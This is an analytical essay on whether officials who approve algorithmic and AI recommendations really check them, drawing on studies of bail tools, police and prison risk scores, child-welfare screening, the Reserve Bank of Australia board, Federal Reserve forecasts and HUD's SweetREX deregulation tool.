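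Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises a more recent study of over 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in Virginia. A recommendation of leniency raised the chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and racial bias persisted. Offenders whose judges followed the advice were also more likely to stay out of jail afterwards, though judges may have followed it mostly for people who already seemed likely to do so. This result looks better than Stevenson and Doleac's earlier one, but they tested whether introducing the tool reduced reoffending overall.

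### Overrides that make decisions worse

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for judging the quality of overrides, because the law states a fairly narrow purpose for bail, which is to ensure that the defendant turns up in court and the public is safe. But nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released, the same obstacle that hid the difference between Bodies B and D.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way round this, using data on pretrial decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 onward. They extrapolate from released defendants to estimate how often all defendants would misbehave if released, then compare each judge with the algorithm over a range of cut-offs that covers the judges' own release rates. The comparison holds only if the extrapolation is sound and the researchers have correctly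 described what judges are trying to achieve.

Judges in the city responded to the tool's advice, with release rates falling sharply at the score where it switched from release to detention. They also often overrode it, for both apparently low-risk and apparently high-risk defendants. When they did, 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Most of these judges therefore resemble Body C, which rejected recommendations at random, and a minority resemble Body B. The court's average overturn rate alone would not show how many judges were of each kind.

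Most judges overrode the bail algorithm badly, which undermines the assumption that an official who often rejects recommendations must be improving decisions. But it doesn't mean that ministers should defer to AI advice on policy. The algorithm predicts a common event from many similar past cases, and researchers can check its predictions for everyone whom judges release. No one has a comparable set of past repeals of stairwell rules. Researchers also couldn't sort ministers into good and bad overriders as the study did with judges, because that takes many decisions by each person.

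Judges may also change how often they override recommendations for reasons unrelated to the cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A study conducted only during a campaign would have overestimated how often these judges usually follow such advice. Public scrutiny, often proposed as a remedy for careless approval, did little to improve outcomes.

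Frequent overrides can also spread the benefits of a tool unevenly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites an earlier paper in which Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky's reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the advice more, and judges rejected low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. An overall override rate would not have revealed the second pattern, which is a difference in treatment within the same court.

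### Agencies where officials seldom disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a civil-society publication on technology and rights, frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer and the system gave each entry 0 to 8 points. Jędrzej Niklas, in an account published by HIIG, a German internet research institute, says the questions sounded open-ended but allowed only set answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

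Clerks reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the profiles. They may well have been rubber-stamping them, but the low rate doesn't prove it, because the clerk who could change a profile was often the person who had entered the answers. A clerk who wanted a different result could have entered a different answer without the records showing an override. A department whose officials write the prompts for an AI adviser would have the same gap in its records. If an official prompts the adviser three times and submits the third answer for approval, the file may show only one recommendation and one acceptance.

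Few people outside the job centres could catch errors. Applicants didn't know how the profiling worked, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right to appeal the result. Some problems could not be fixed by clerks either. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to decisions its developers made behind the scenes. A clerk who carefully corrected one jobseeker's profile would have left such a discrepancy in place for everyone else. This is a closer parallel to policy advice than most of the court studies, because the error was in the standard rather than in its application to one person.

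Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again, and the score determines how closely they protect her. Officers can raise the score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that officials gave about the same figure ten years later. Officers' behaviour may have barely changed, or the officials may have been repeating an old number.

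The same investigation found that 55 of the 98 murdered women in a judicial review had been scored as negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but it doesn't give a detection rate. If, say, 80% of all the women police assessed had such scores, these women would be underrepresented among the homicides, at 56%, and the tool would be sorting cases in the right direction. To show that officers missed something, a reviewer would need to know what each officer could have found out on the day of the assessment. Among all women scored as negligible risk, 8% reported further harm, as did 14% of those scored as low risk, so officers often had something to find, at least in principle.

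Eticas (2024) provides better evidence of weak checking. Eticas, which audits algorithms, examined VioGen from outside after its offer of an internal audit did not go ahead. According to the findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk score in 5% of cases, and did so less when they felt overworked. A woman's risk does not depend on how busy the police are, so if the pattern is real, some corrections depended on the officer's workload rather than on the case. Eticas warns that its sample does not represent all victims and their lawyers.

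Agreement is just as common in Catalan prisons, where RisCanvi estimates the risk that inmates will reoffend. Professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the tool, but they reportedly do so about 3% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* likewise says that their evaluation matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas' *RisCanvi* interprets this agreement as acceptance by default.

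Such rare disagreement with RisCanvi can also be read more favourably. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo, writing for the Catalan research institution ICREA, reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If the two are equally good, a professional has no general reason to override it, though the difference in leniency makes the rarity of overrides a little surprising. Euronews (2024) reported on an audit by the firm Dribia, which had access to justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality. But Dribia also found that the algorithm did not identify inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend, although they were. If that weakness affected, for example, 10% of assessments, staff who changed 3% of assessments could have corrected at most three in ten of the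 affected ones.

The agreement rate also leaves out every decision made without a current score. A RisCanvi assessment is valid for six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

### The effort of refusing, and the records that stay closed

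The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend enforcement action against migrants. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training documents for it, and EIN, an immigration law information service, summarises the Guardian's report on them. An official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes about the reasons, but "no explanation is required" to accept one.

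Approving takes less work than refusing, as it did for the Ming emperors, but officials can still refuse often. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, and they rejected about half. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's permission and rejected a third. The judges needed to say only a few words on the phone, though, and they have a standing that junior caseworkers lack. Stevenson and Doleac concluded from Virginia's experience that risk scores are a poor way to carry out reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from the advice. By the same reasoning, requiring extra paperwork for rejections encourages compliance, and a body that wants officials to exercise judgment should ask for reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations.

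There is no public figure for how often Home Office officials reject IPIC's recommendations. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of its IPIC documents to protect the operation of immigration controls. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO about a separate matter, the processing of migrants' personal data. The complaint alleges that migrants seem to face automated decisions without adequate human review. This is the complainant's account, and only Home Office figures could confirm or refute it.

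In December 2024 the investigative newsroom Civio asked how many cases Veripol, the Spanish police's AI tool for spotting false crime reports, had processed and how often it had judged a report to be false. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025), the interior ministry replied that the police had stopped using the tool on 21 October 2024, and refused to release the figures. If agencies can withhold the records of tools they have retired, outsiders may never learn whether anyone checked the tools' output.

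For courts where AI drafts the rulings, nobody seems to have published a record comparable to those from Kentucky or Virginia. Such a record would have to include each draft and the ruling the judge signed. It would also have to indicate which drafts were wrong, because a judge who reworded every draft without changing any outcome would still have an amendment rate of 100%.

### The fault in Allegheny County's scores

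Software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created the kind of test that these other records lack. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from the family's administrative records. If the tool rates any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

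For a time the live database wrongly returned zeros for some of the score's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the tool should have displayed. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

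Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also overrode the mandatory label more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the label but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and at most 34% of the correct ones. The workers could therefore tell correct labels from mistaken ones, but only weakly: their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was a little over 0.2, or possibly somewhat more, compared with 2.9 for the imaginary Body B.

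Workers did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest, or nearly 0.8 on the same scale. They were about as likely to investigate a case that deserved the mandatory label whatever number they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. In the 11-to-15 group, investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions, but it is a partial check because the investigators work for the same agency.

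Workers may not have detected the fault in the scores. A family with a long history in the records is also likely to prompt a worrying phone call, so a worker could reach the right decision from the call alone without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have noticed the fault had the tool displayed the facts behind each score, which implies that they corrected its effects case by case without identifying the cause. The steady rate across displayed scores also suggests that the score made little difference to decisions about the families who most deserved attention, so it is hard to see why investigations of that group rose after the launch.

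Despite these doubts, the study is better evidence of substantive ratification than any overturn rate, because it compares how the same workers treated right and wrong scores in real cases. A similar accident happened in Maryland, where people miscalculated the sentences that state guidelines recommended to judges. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of that research, judges tended to accept mistakenly short sentences for violent offences and to discount recommendations that were mistakenly long. The errors still affected the sentences people received, so the judges caught only some of them.

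The Allegheny tool is still in use and still disputed. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as a way to improve child safety. WESA (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was looking into complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. A family is now suing the county, and according to the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), the family's lawyers say a caseworker explained the removal of their child by saying, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If that is true, staff were using a score meant for screening phone calls to justify a much more serious decision, which the score-fault study did not cover.

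De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' performance mainly to two conditions. The workers could hear the call and open the original records, so they had information that the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the paper leaves open whether people hired later would do as well. Neither condition is guaranteed for AI policy advice. If one system gathers the evidence on stairwells, summarises it and recommends the repeal, an official who reads only the summary has no independent information to check it against. In a few years, the department may also have no one who has reviewed a regulation without the system's help.

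## Central bank boards and the advice of their staff

The board of a central bank sets policy for a whole country, whereas bail judges and call workers apply a standard to one person at a time. The board usually decides after reading forecasts and advice from the bank's own economists. Few other bodies that ratify policy advice leave so much to study, because a board makes many decisions a year for decades, each decision is a number, and outsiders eventually learn what happened to inflation and unemployment.

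Nearly all staff advice to central bank boards has come from people, so the record of how boards treat it is only an analogy for AI advice. One difference is that a human adviser may also vote on the decision. At the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), for example, the governor directs the staff, recommends an interest rate and chairs the board that decides on it. An AI system has no vote, although the official who commissioned it may have one.

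### From staff forecast to vote

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) sets a target for the cash rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks, which influences what households and firms pay to borrow. In 2022 the Australian government asked three experts to examine how the RBA did this. Their report, *An RBA fit for the future* (Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia, 2023), describes a process of about two weeks for setting the target.

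First, the governor and deputy governor met the economists who follow the economy and the financial markets to review the latest data and discuss policy. A week later, executives and senior staff went through the draft papers for the board, which left one day to incorporate comments. The governor, deputy governor and assistant governors wrote the paper on the rate decision and usually recommended a rate. The papers went out on a Friday. The board met the following Tuesday for a little under four hours and decided by broad agreement.

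Six of the nine board members came from outside, and the other three were the governor, the deputy governor and the head of the Treasury. The Taipei Times reported in April 2023 that only one of the six was an economist. The outside members spent a day or two a month on the job, compared with about three days a week for their counterparts at the Bank of England.

The staff had already finished arguing about a recommendation by the time these six outside members saw it. The members had little access to anyone below the assistant governors and did not attend the internal meetings. MNI, a financial news service, quoted Michele Bullock, who succeeded Philip Lowe as governor in 2023, as saying that the governor briefed members on the views of senior staff and pointed out where those views differed. The board therefore relied on the governor to pass on staff objections to the governor's own recommendation.

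### A decade without a refusal

According to the review, the board never decided against the executive's recommendation between 2016 and 2019. The review also cites the RBA as saying that the board had not voted against one "in at least the last decade". At eleven meetings a year, that is roughly 44 decisions in the shorter period and 110 in the longer one. "Voted" is a loose word here, because the old board recorded no individual votes. The overturn rate of zero in both periods therefore doesn't show whether any members argued against a recommendation and then gave way.

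This record alone can't show that the board was a rubber stamp, since the executive may have proposed only what it knew the members would accept. The recommendations are more informative. From 2016 to 2019, underlying inflation averaged 1.6%, below the 2% to 3% target. The board cut the cash rate to 1.5% in 2016 and then left it there for 30 meetings in a row. The RBA's forecasts had inflation reaching the bottom of the target range at best, and unemployment staying above the level it thought sustainable. Members could see that the recommended policy would probably fall short on both inflation and unemployment.

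The executive accepted this because cheaper loans might have encouraged households to take on even more debt, which could have made a later downturn worse. Whether that reason was good enough is still disputed. The review cites research suggesting that interest rates are a costly way to restrain debt, and an estimate by the economists Isaac Gross and Andrew Leigh that the policy put the equivalent of 270,000 people out of work for a year. That estimate relies on a model and on hindsight, so it doesn't prove that the recommendations were flawed when the board approved them.

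A board exercising judgment would at least have examined the trade-off, and this one did so once, in mid-2017, when members received a paper setting out the arguments for and against the strategy, with an assessment by an overseas expert. The review found little sign that they seriously reopened the question over the next two years, while inflation kept falling short. Most of the papers described new data and seldom set out alternatives, though there were exceptions, such as a late-2018 paper that summarised arguments for a higher or lower rate. In May 2022 the executive offered options without recommending any, so the board's choice could not count as approving or refusing a recommendation.

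The pandemic provides better evidence of weak checking. In November 2020 the board approved a programme to buy government bonds. According to its papers, the economic effect would probably be small, but they included no analysis to support this and described the financial risks only in general terms. The RBA later estimated that the programme would cost it between A$35 billion and A$58 billion, and that it had added A$25 billion to economic output over three years, before adjusting for inflation. The cost was so high partly because interest rates rose much faster than anyone had planned for, which members could not have known would happen. But they could see at the time that the papers did not weigh costs against benefits in detail, and the review found no sign that they had asked for such an analysis.

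Other decisions of that period bypassed the board, so an overturn rate leaves them out. In a speech in October 2020, Lowe said that the RBA did not expect to raise the cash rate for at least three years. The board had received no written briefing proposing such a promise, although members knew that the forecasts implied it and had received a paper in 2019 on the risks of tying guidance to a date. The RBA was also holding down the yield on three-year government bonds. Nobody consulted the board about extending this policy in September 2020 or about giving it up in October 2021, and nobody told members that senior staff had discussed in mid-2021 how to end it.

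### The governor's reply

Lowe did not recognise the review's description of the board. He told reporters that the idea of members meekly accepting his recommendations was very far from his experience. "They're probing, they challenge me and sometimes I speak last in the meetings," he said, according to the RBA's *Transcript of Question & Answer Session Reserve Bank Review*. He also pointed out that the panel "did not sit in the Boardroom".

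The panel had interviewed all nine current members and 18 former ones and read the board's papers and minutes, but it had not watched the board at work. Lowe had, though he was also defending his own advice. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Some members told the panel that their role was to give an informed second opinion, or a "pub test" of how the public might take a decision. People in that role can ask many hard questions without being able to reject the answers. Bullock later described the meetings in similar terms, saying there was "never any shortage of questions – just a shortage of time" to deal with them, according to AAP's *RBA cash rate meetings to stretch over two days*.

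Lowe also argued that a different structure would not have led to fundamentally different results, because central banks elsewhere had made the same mistakes. Since the old board adopted every recommendation, its added value was zero, unless its questions led the executive to write better recommendations later. If Lowe is right, a more expert board might not have added much more value in those years.

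The review's evidence shows that board members had little chance of catching a subtle flaw and sometimes let an obvious gap pass. It doesn't establish that the board was a rubber stamp, because nobody knows what the board would have done with a plainly bad recommendation. A minister who receives an AI system's recommendation four days before signing, with no alternatives and no access to whoever ran the system, would be in much the same position as the board members.

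### The new board and its split votes

On 1 March 2025 a new Monetary Policy Board took over. It has the same mix of nine seats as the old board, but the government now advertises the six outside positions and selects people using a list of required skills. According to the RBA's *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia*, from December 2025, members' briefings now include alternative paths for interest rates and a summary of what staff said in large internal discussions. Members also hear from staff specialists at various levels before each meeting. The board meets eight times a year instead of eleven, for longer each time. According to AAP, meetings now begin on a Monday afternoon and finish on the Tuesday, so that members can consider the arguments overnight.

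Members have also gained some access to outside opinion. They met 11 external economists on 3 June 2026, according to the RBA's *Expert Advisory Group Meetings* (2026). These meetings come closer to providing independent information than anything in the old Friday papers, but RBA staff choose who attends, and the meetings are not part of the board's regular deliberations on interest rates.

Since July 2025, the RBA has published how many board members voted each way, without their names (Shteyman, *RBA to air board's disagreement in meeting minutes*). That month the board split over whether to cut the rate, and the majority thought holding steady fitted a "cautious and predictable" strategy (Action Forex, *RBA Minutes July 2025*). The RBA's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* from March 2026 reports an even closer vote. In November 2026 the board raised the rate to its highest level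 since late 2008, again with three members against (The Bull, *RBA Minutes Reveal Divided Board*, 2026).

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | What the minority wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hold at 3.85% | 6–3 | A cut |
| March 2026 | Raise to 4.10% | 5–4 | No change |
| November 2026 | Raise to 4.85% | 6–3 | No increase |

These splits don't show whether the board has begun to reject its staff's advice after a decade without a refusal. A 5–4 vote for the March 2026 increase could have come about in two ways. If the executive recommended the increase, and the governor and deputy governor voted for it with three others, the board accepted the advice. If the two of them wanted to wait and five of the other seven members outvoted them, the board overruled its two most senior advisers. Alan Kohler, a columnist for The New Daily, raised this problem before the new board existed. He asked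 which side the governor would be on if a vote went five to four, and argued that the public should learn when the outside members had defeated the executive.

The staff may also have made no recommendation for the board to reject. The RBA's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026) for March set out a case for raising the rate and a case for waiting, but do not mention which the staff preferred. The board papers might show whether the staff made a recommendation, but the RBA will keep them closed for seven years, two more than the review proposed, so outsiders will not be able to compare the March vote with the advice until 2033.

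The counts do support the weaker conclusion that any recommendations the executive made in March, July and November did not dictate how every member voted. Whatever single rate it might have recommended at each meeting, at least four members voted for a different one in March, and at least three did in July and in November. The board as a whole may still have approved every recommendation.

The RBA's March minutes are better evidence of judgment than the split vote alone, because they show that four of the nine board members doubted part of the staff's analysis and could explain why. All nine agreed that the RBA would probably have to raise rates soon, but they disagreed about whether to act immediately or wait for more information about the war in the Middle East. The staff judged that demand exceeded what the economy could supply by slightly more than before. The four members in the minority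 thought the data did not clearly show this. They gave more weight to weak household spending and slower growth in labour costs, and were less convinced that the job market had tightened.

In November the members seem to have differed over risks. According to the RBA's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026) for that month, the staff now expected inflation to stay above the target range until late 2027, about three quarters later than in their previous forecast. The same forecasts showed unemployment rising more than the staff had expected in August. *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of 'sharper' downturn* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported that three members voted against the increase because they feared a sharper downturn. A member could accept every number in the forecasts and still vote either way, depending on how much they worried about lost jobs compared with lasting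 inflation.

It is also unclear how much the reforms changed. Nobody published the old board's votes, so it may have been just as divided in private. Bullock and two of the outside members who voted in March 2026, Ian Harper and Carolyn Hewson, had sat on the board the review criticised. An oil shock that both raises prices and threatens jobs would divide most committees, whatever briefings they received.

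### Do policymakers improve on their staff's forecasts?

Even if a board had clearly overruled its staff, it might have made the decision worse. Economists have a way of testing for this at the US Federal Reserve, where both the staff and the members of the rate-setting Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) write down forecasts. Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can estimate

outcome = *a* + *b* × (staff forecast) + *c* × (policymakers' forecast) + error.

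The weights *b* and *c* show how someone who had both forecasts should have combined them. If the two weights add up to one, the equation becomes

outcome − staff forecast = *a* + *c* × (policymakers' forecast − staff forecast) + error.

In this form, *c* is the fraction of the gap between the policymakers' forecast and the staff's that tends to prove justified. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3%, the policymakers forecast 3.4%, and *a* is zero. If *c* is 0, the best prediction is 3%, and the policymakers' forecast adds nothing to the staff's. If *c* is 0.5, the best prediction is 3.2%.

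The weight can be low even when policymakers know something the staff don't, because their departures also contain errors. Suppose each departure is the sum of real knowledge, typically worth 0.1 percentage points, and an unrelated error, typically 0.2 points. The weight is the variance of the knowledge divided by the variance of the whole departure, which is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2.

The test also can't identify a perfect rubber stamp. If policymakers simply copied the staff's numbers, there would be no departures to estimate *c* from. A weight near zero therefore means that policymakers formed their own views, but those views did not help.

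*The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), by Christina Romer and David Romer, compared the forecasts that FOMC members made twice a year with the staff forecasts they had already seen. The best combination of the two for predicting inflation and unemployment put almost all the weight on the staff and almost none on the committee. The results for economic growth were less clear. The gaps between the two sets of forecasts also helped to predict unusual changes in interest rates, which suggests that policymakers acted on their disagreements with the staff. This evidence suggests that the FOMC did not simply ratify the staff's views, but that its own forecasts of inflation and unemployment added almost no useful information. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied also departed from the advice they received without improving on it.

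Later studies are more favorable to the committee. In *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (2018), Carola Binder and Samantha Wetzel repeated the comparison and found that policymakers' forecasts could add value under some economic conditions. For the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Ilias Filippou, James Mitchell and My Nguyen used almost 40 years of meeting transcripts and staff documents to examine policymakers' discussions as well as their numerical forecasts. They found that the committee's discussion of risks helped predict unusually good or bad outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment. For inflation, both the discussion and the point forecasts had some value.

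The difference between words and numbers may explain part of the disagreement. A member who thinks unemployment will most likely be 5%, but sees a one-in-ten chance of 8%, may still write down 5%. The member would mention the risk of 8% in the discussion, but a test that used only the written forecast would miss it. Testers who collect only an approver's verdict on an AI recommendation could likewise miss the approver's most useful comments.

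The test can also count a policy success as a forecasting error. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3%, but the committee correctly sees that it is heading for 4% and raises rates enough to bring it down to 3%. The staff's forecast then looks perfect, and the committee's looks a percentage point too high. The weights don't measure values either. The November 2026 vote in Australia shows that people can agree on a forecast and still disagree about the rate, and a regression can't determine how much unemployment they should accept in return for lower inflation.

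The results probably overstate how well bodies that ratify AI advice would do at improving on it. FOMC members are mostly specialists, and those who run the regional Federal Reserve Banks have their own research staff, so they have independent information that a minister or a part-time board member usually lacks. If even they found it hard to improve on the staff's forecasts, a less expert body has little reason to expect that adjusting a good system's forecasts will help. It might do better to focus on what the forecasts leave out, such as unusual risks and the choice between competing aims.

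Few bodies could take the test now, because their members don't write down forecasts. Kohler suggested that RBA board members publish their expectations for interest rates, as FOMC members do. A department could similarly ask each approver to estimate a proposal's cost or effect before the decision. After enough proposals, it could compare those estimates with the AI system's.

### Where AI enters rate-setting

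So far, AI has contributed to the analysis behind rate decisions. In April 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) disclosed that it had been using a machine-learning model to help prepare policy since late 2022. Such models find patterns in data without economists specifying every relationship in advance. The RBA uses data science techniques to help summarise what firms tell its staff about business conditions. No central bank appears to have announced that an AI system recommends its interest rate.

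These arrangements add a layer of approval below the board, because staff decide how far to trust a model's forecast before the board decides how far to trust the staff. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 3.5%, the staff think this is too high, and their paper to the board forecasts 2.8%. A member who sees only the 2.8% cannot tell that the model's forecast was higher, just as members of the old RBA board depended on the governor to hear about disagreements among the staff. If the staff instead adopt the model's 3.5% unchanged, the board may believe it is relying on economists' judgment when it is relying on a model that few of them questioned.

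A central bank that kept the forecasts of its model, staff and board could extend the added-value test by giving each a separate weight. This would show whether the staff improve on the model as well as whether the board improves on the staff. Collecting enough forecasts would take a long time, though. The ECB publishes new projections four times a year, so a model in use since late 2022 would have contributed to about 14 rounds by the time of the disclosure. Romer and Romer had more than 20 years of forecasts, and their results for growth were still unclear.

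## Reports of AI-recommended rule changes in government

Outside central banking, several government bodies have used AI, or planned to use it, to recommend or draft rules for officials to approve. These cases are closer to AI policy advice than anything in the court or central bank records, but the evidence about them is weaker. Most of it is instructions, sales slides and what employees told reporters. Nobody seems to have published a set of AI recommendations on rules and what officials did about each one.

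### HUD's deregulation spreadsheet

The most detailed documents concern SweetREX, the tool at the US housing department (HUD) that the stairwell example is based on. It was produced by a team at HUD from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk ran until May 2025. The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, who was a third-year university student when he joined the team, according to WIRED. The legal nonprofit Democracy Forward obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests, and FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* described them in May 2026.

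According to the slides HUD released, the software fetched the statutes behind each section of the regulations, compared them with the section, and recommended that staff keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Some of its nine criteria were legal, such as whether the section had a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Others concerned policy, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits. The slide on the model's inputs lists only legal authorities and statutory text, which contain little evidence about costs or benefits. HUD withheld the contents of a slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", so outsiders can't tell how strongly the prompts steered the software towards deletion.

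The plan had people checking the software's work at several points:

1. The software analysed the regulations and listed its recommendations in a spreadsheet.
2. Policy staff reviewed each row, and lawyers could review it too.
3. Lawyers uploaded the spreadsheet, and the software drafted two versions of the repeal. One was a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment first. The other was a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
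4. Lawyers edited the drafts and sent them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules.
5. After the public had commented, the software grouped the comments into arguments, and lawyers chose which ones belonged in the final rule.
6. The software emailed a draft of the final rule within minutes, for lawyers to edit and submit.

The slides promised to cut the time for drafting the first documents from 10 hours per section to half an hour, and assured staff that agency teams would make all the decisions. But after the second step, those teams would mostly edit text the software had written. Public comments, for example from tenants or fire officers, could have given them independent information, but lawyers would first see the comments as the software had grouped them. A lawyer would have to read the original comments to notice an argument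 the software had left out.

The rules for reviewing the spreadsheet existed by 27 May 2025, when Scott Langmack of the DOGE team emailed them to a HUD colleague. According to the instructions (Langmack, 2025), "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", and anyone who disagrees should record a reason. The instructions refer to "the system" without mentioning AI. In *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, Democracy Forward infers that AI produced the spreadsheets, partly because the email turned up in a search for records about AI. The inference is safe because the SweetREX papers repeat the instructions almost word for word.

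How much work a reviewer had to do depended on the answer:

| Software's finding | Reviewer's response | Written reason | Further review of the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute does not require it | Agree, so delete | None | None |
| Statute does not require it | Disagree, so keep | 3–4 sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| Statute requires it | Agree, so keep | None | Look for parts to delete |
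| Statute requires it | Disagree, so delete | About 1 sentence | None |

Reviewers who chose to delete a section had only a few administrative columns left to complete, whatever the software had found, but those who chose to keep it had to continue looking for parts to delete. Reviewers could also exclude a section from the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covered it, but they had to give a reason for that too.

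An administration that campaigned on cutting regulation can reasonably ask officials to explain what a rule is for. The written objections would also help an auditor by showing what the reviewers had noticed, but the rows where nobody wrote anything are a problem.

### What a blank row can mean

Because deletion was the default, a blank row would presumably count as consent. A reviewer who left a row blank may have read the recommendation and agreed with it, run out of time, or never looked at the row. The reviewer may also have disagreed but decided that objecting wasn't worth writing four sentences and meeting with the DOGE team.

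Suppose the software proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 100 are flawed, and reviewers read 40% of the rows. Of the flawed proposals, they never read 60, miss the problem in 10, notice it but let it pass in another 10, and object to 20. They leave all 900 sound proposals blank, whether or not they have read them. The spreadsheet then has 980 blank rows, and 80 of those proposals, or 8.2%, are flawed, compared with 10% if there had been no review. A proposal with a blank row is therefore only slightly less likely to be flawed than an unreviewed one.

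Now suppose that every section stays in force unless a reviewer marks it for deletion. If the reviewers read the same rows equally carefully, they mark the 360 sound proposals they have read and the 10 flawed ones whose problems they missed. Flawed proposals then make up 2.7% of the approved deletions, about a third of the share when unmarked sections were deleted by default. However, 540 sound deletions have to wait until someone reads them, and the method works only if reviewers don't mark rows they haven't read. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the default is the fallback, and whoever chooses it gains power over the result.

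HUD's spreadsheet let reviewers select "agree", so an auditor with the completed file could count those rows separately from the blank ones. It also had columns for marking the policy and legal reviews complete, but according to the reviewer guide, these are for the department's own use and the AI application does not refer to them. The software would apparently draft a repeal even if nobody had marked either review complete.

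If reviewers objected to one row in ten near the top of the sheet but only one in a hundred near the bottom, they probably ran out of time or patience, unless someone had sorted the most contentious sections to the top.

### Speed, errors and an unknown outcome

The Washington Post obtained DOGE slides dated 1 July 2025. Its report, as excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, describes a plan to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and cut roughly half of them. The slides presented HUD as a success. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the AI tool had made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections there in under two weeks, and that three HUD employees separately confirmed it had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation or more.

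The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that DOGE had already deleted these sections. But the slide, as quoted in News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, refers to "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections". A decision could have been to keep a section, and a decision to delete one would still have had to go through the rest of the rule-making process. It is also unclear whether staff or the software made the decisions.

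The speed doesn't prove that nobody read the sections. At 15 minutes each, 1,083 sections would take about 270 hours, which three or four people could manage in two weeks of full-time work. At an hour each, it would take about 14 people. Few lawyers may have been available, though. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from June 2025 that HUD's legal office had lost 39% of its staff, including many of its managing attorneys. In the instructions, Langmack also promised that attorneys would help discuss staff objections only "at times", when they were available.

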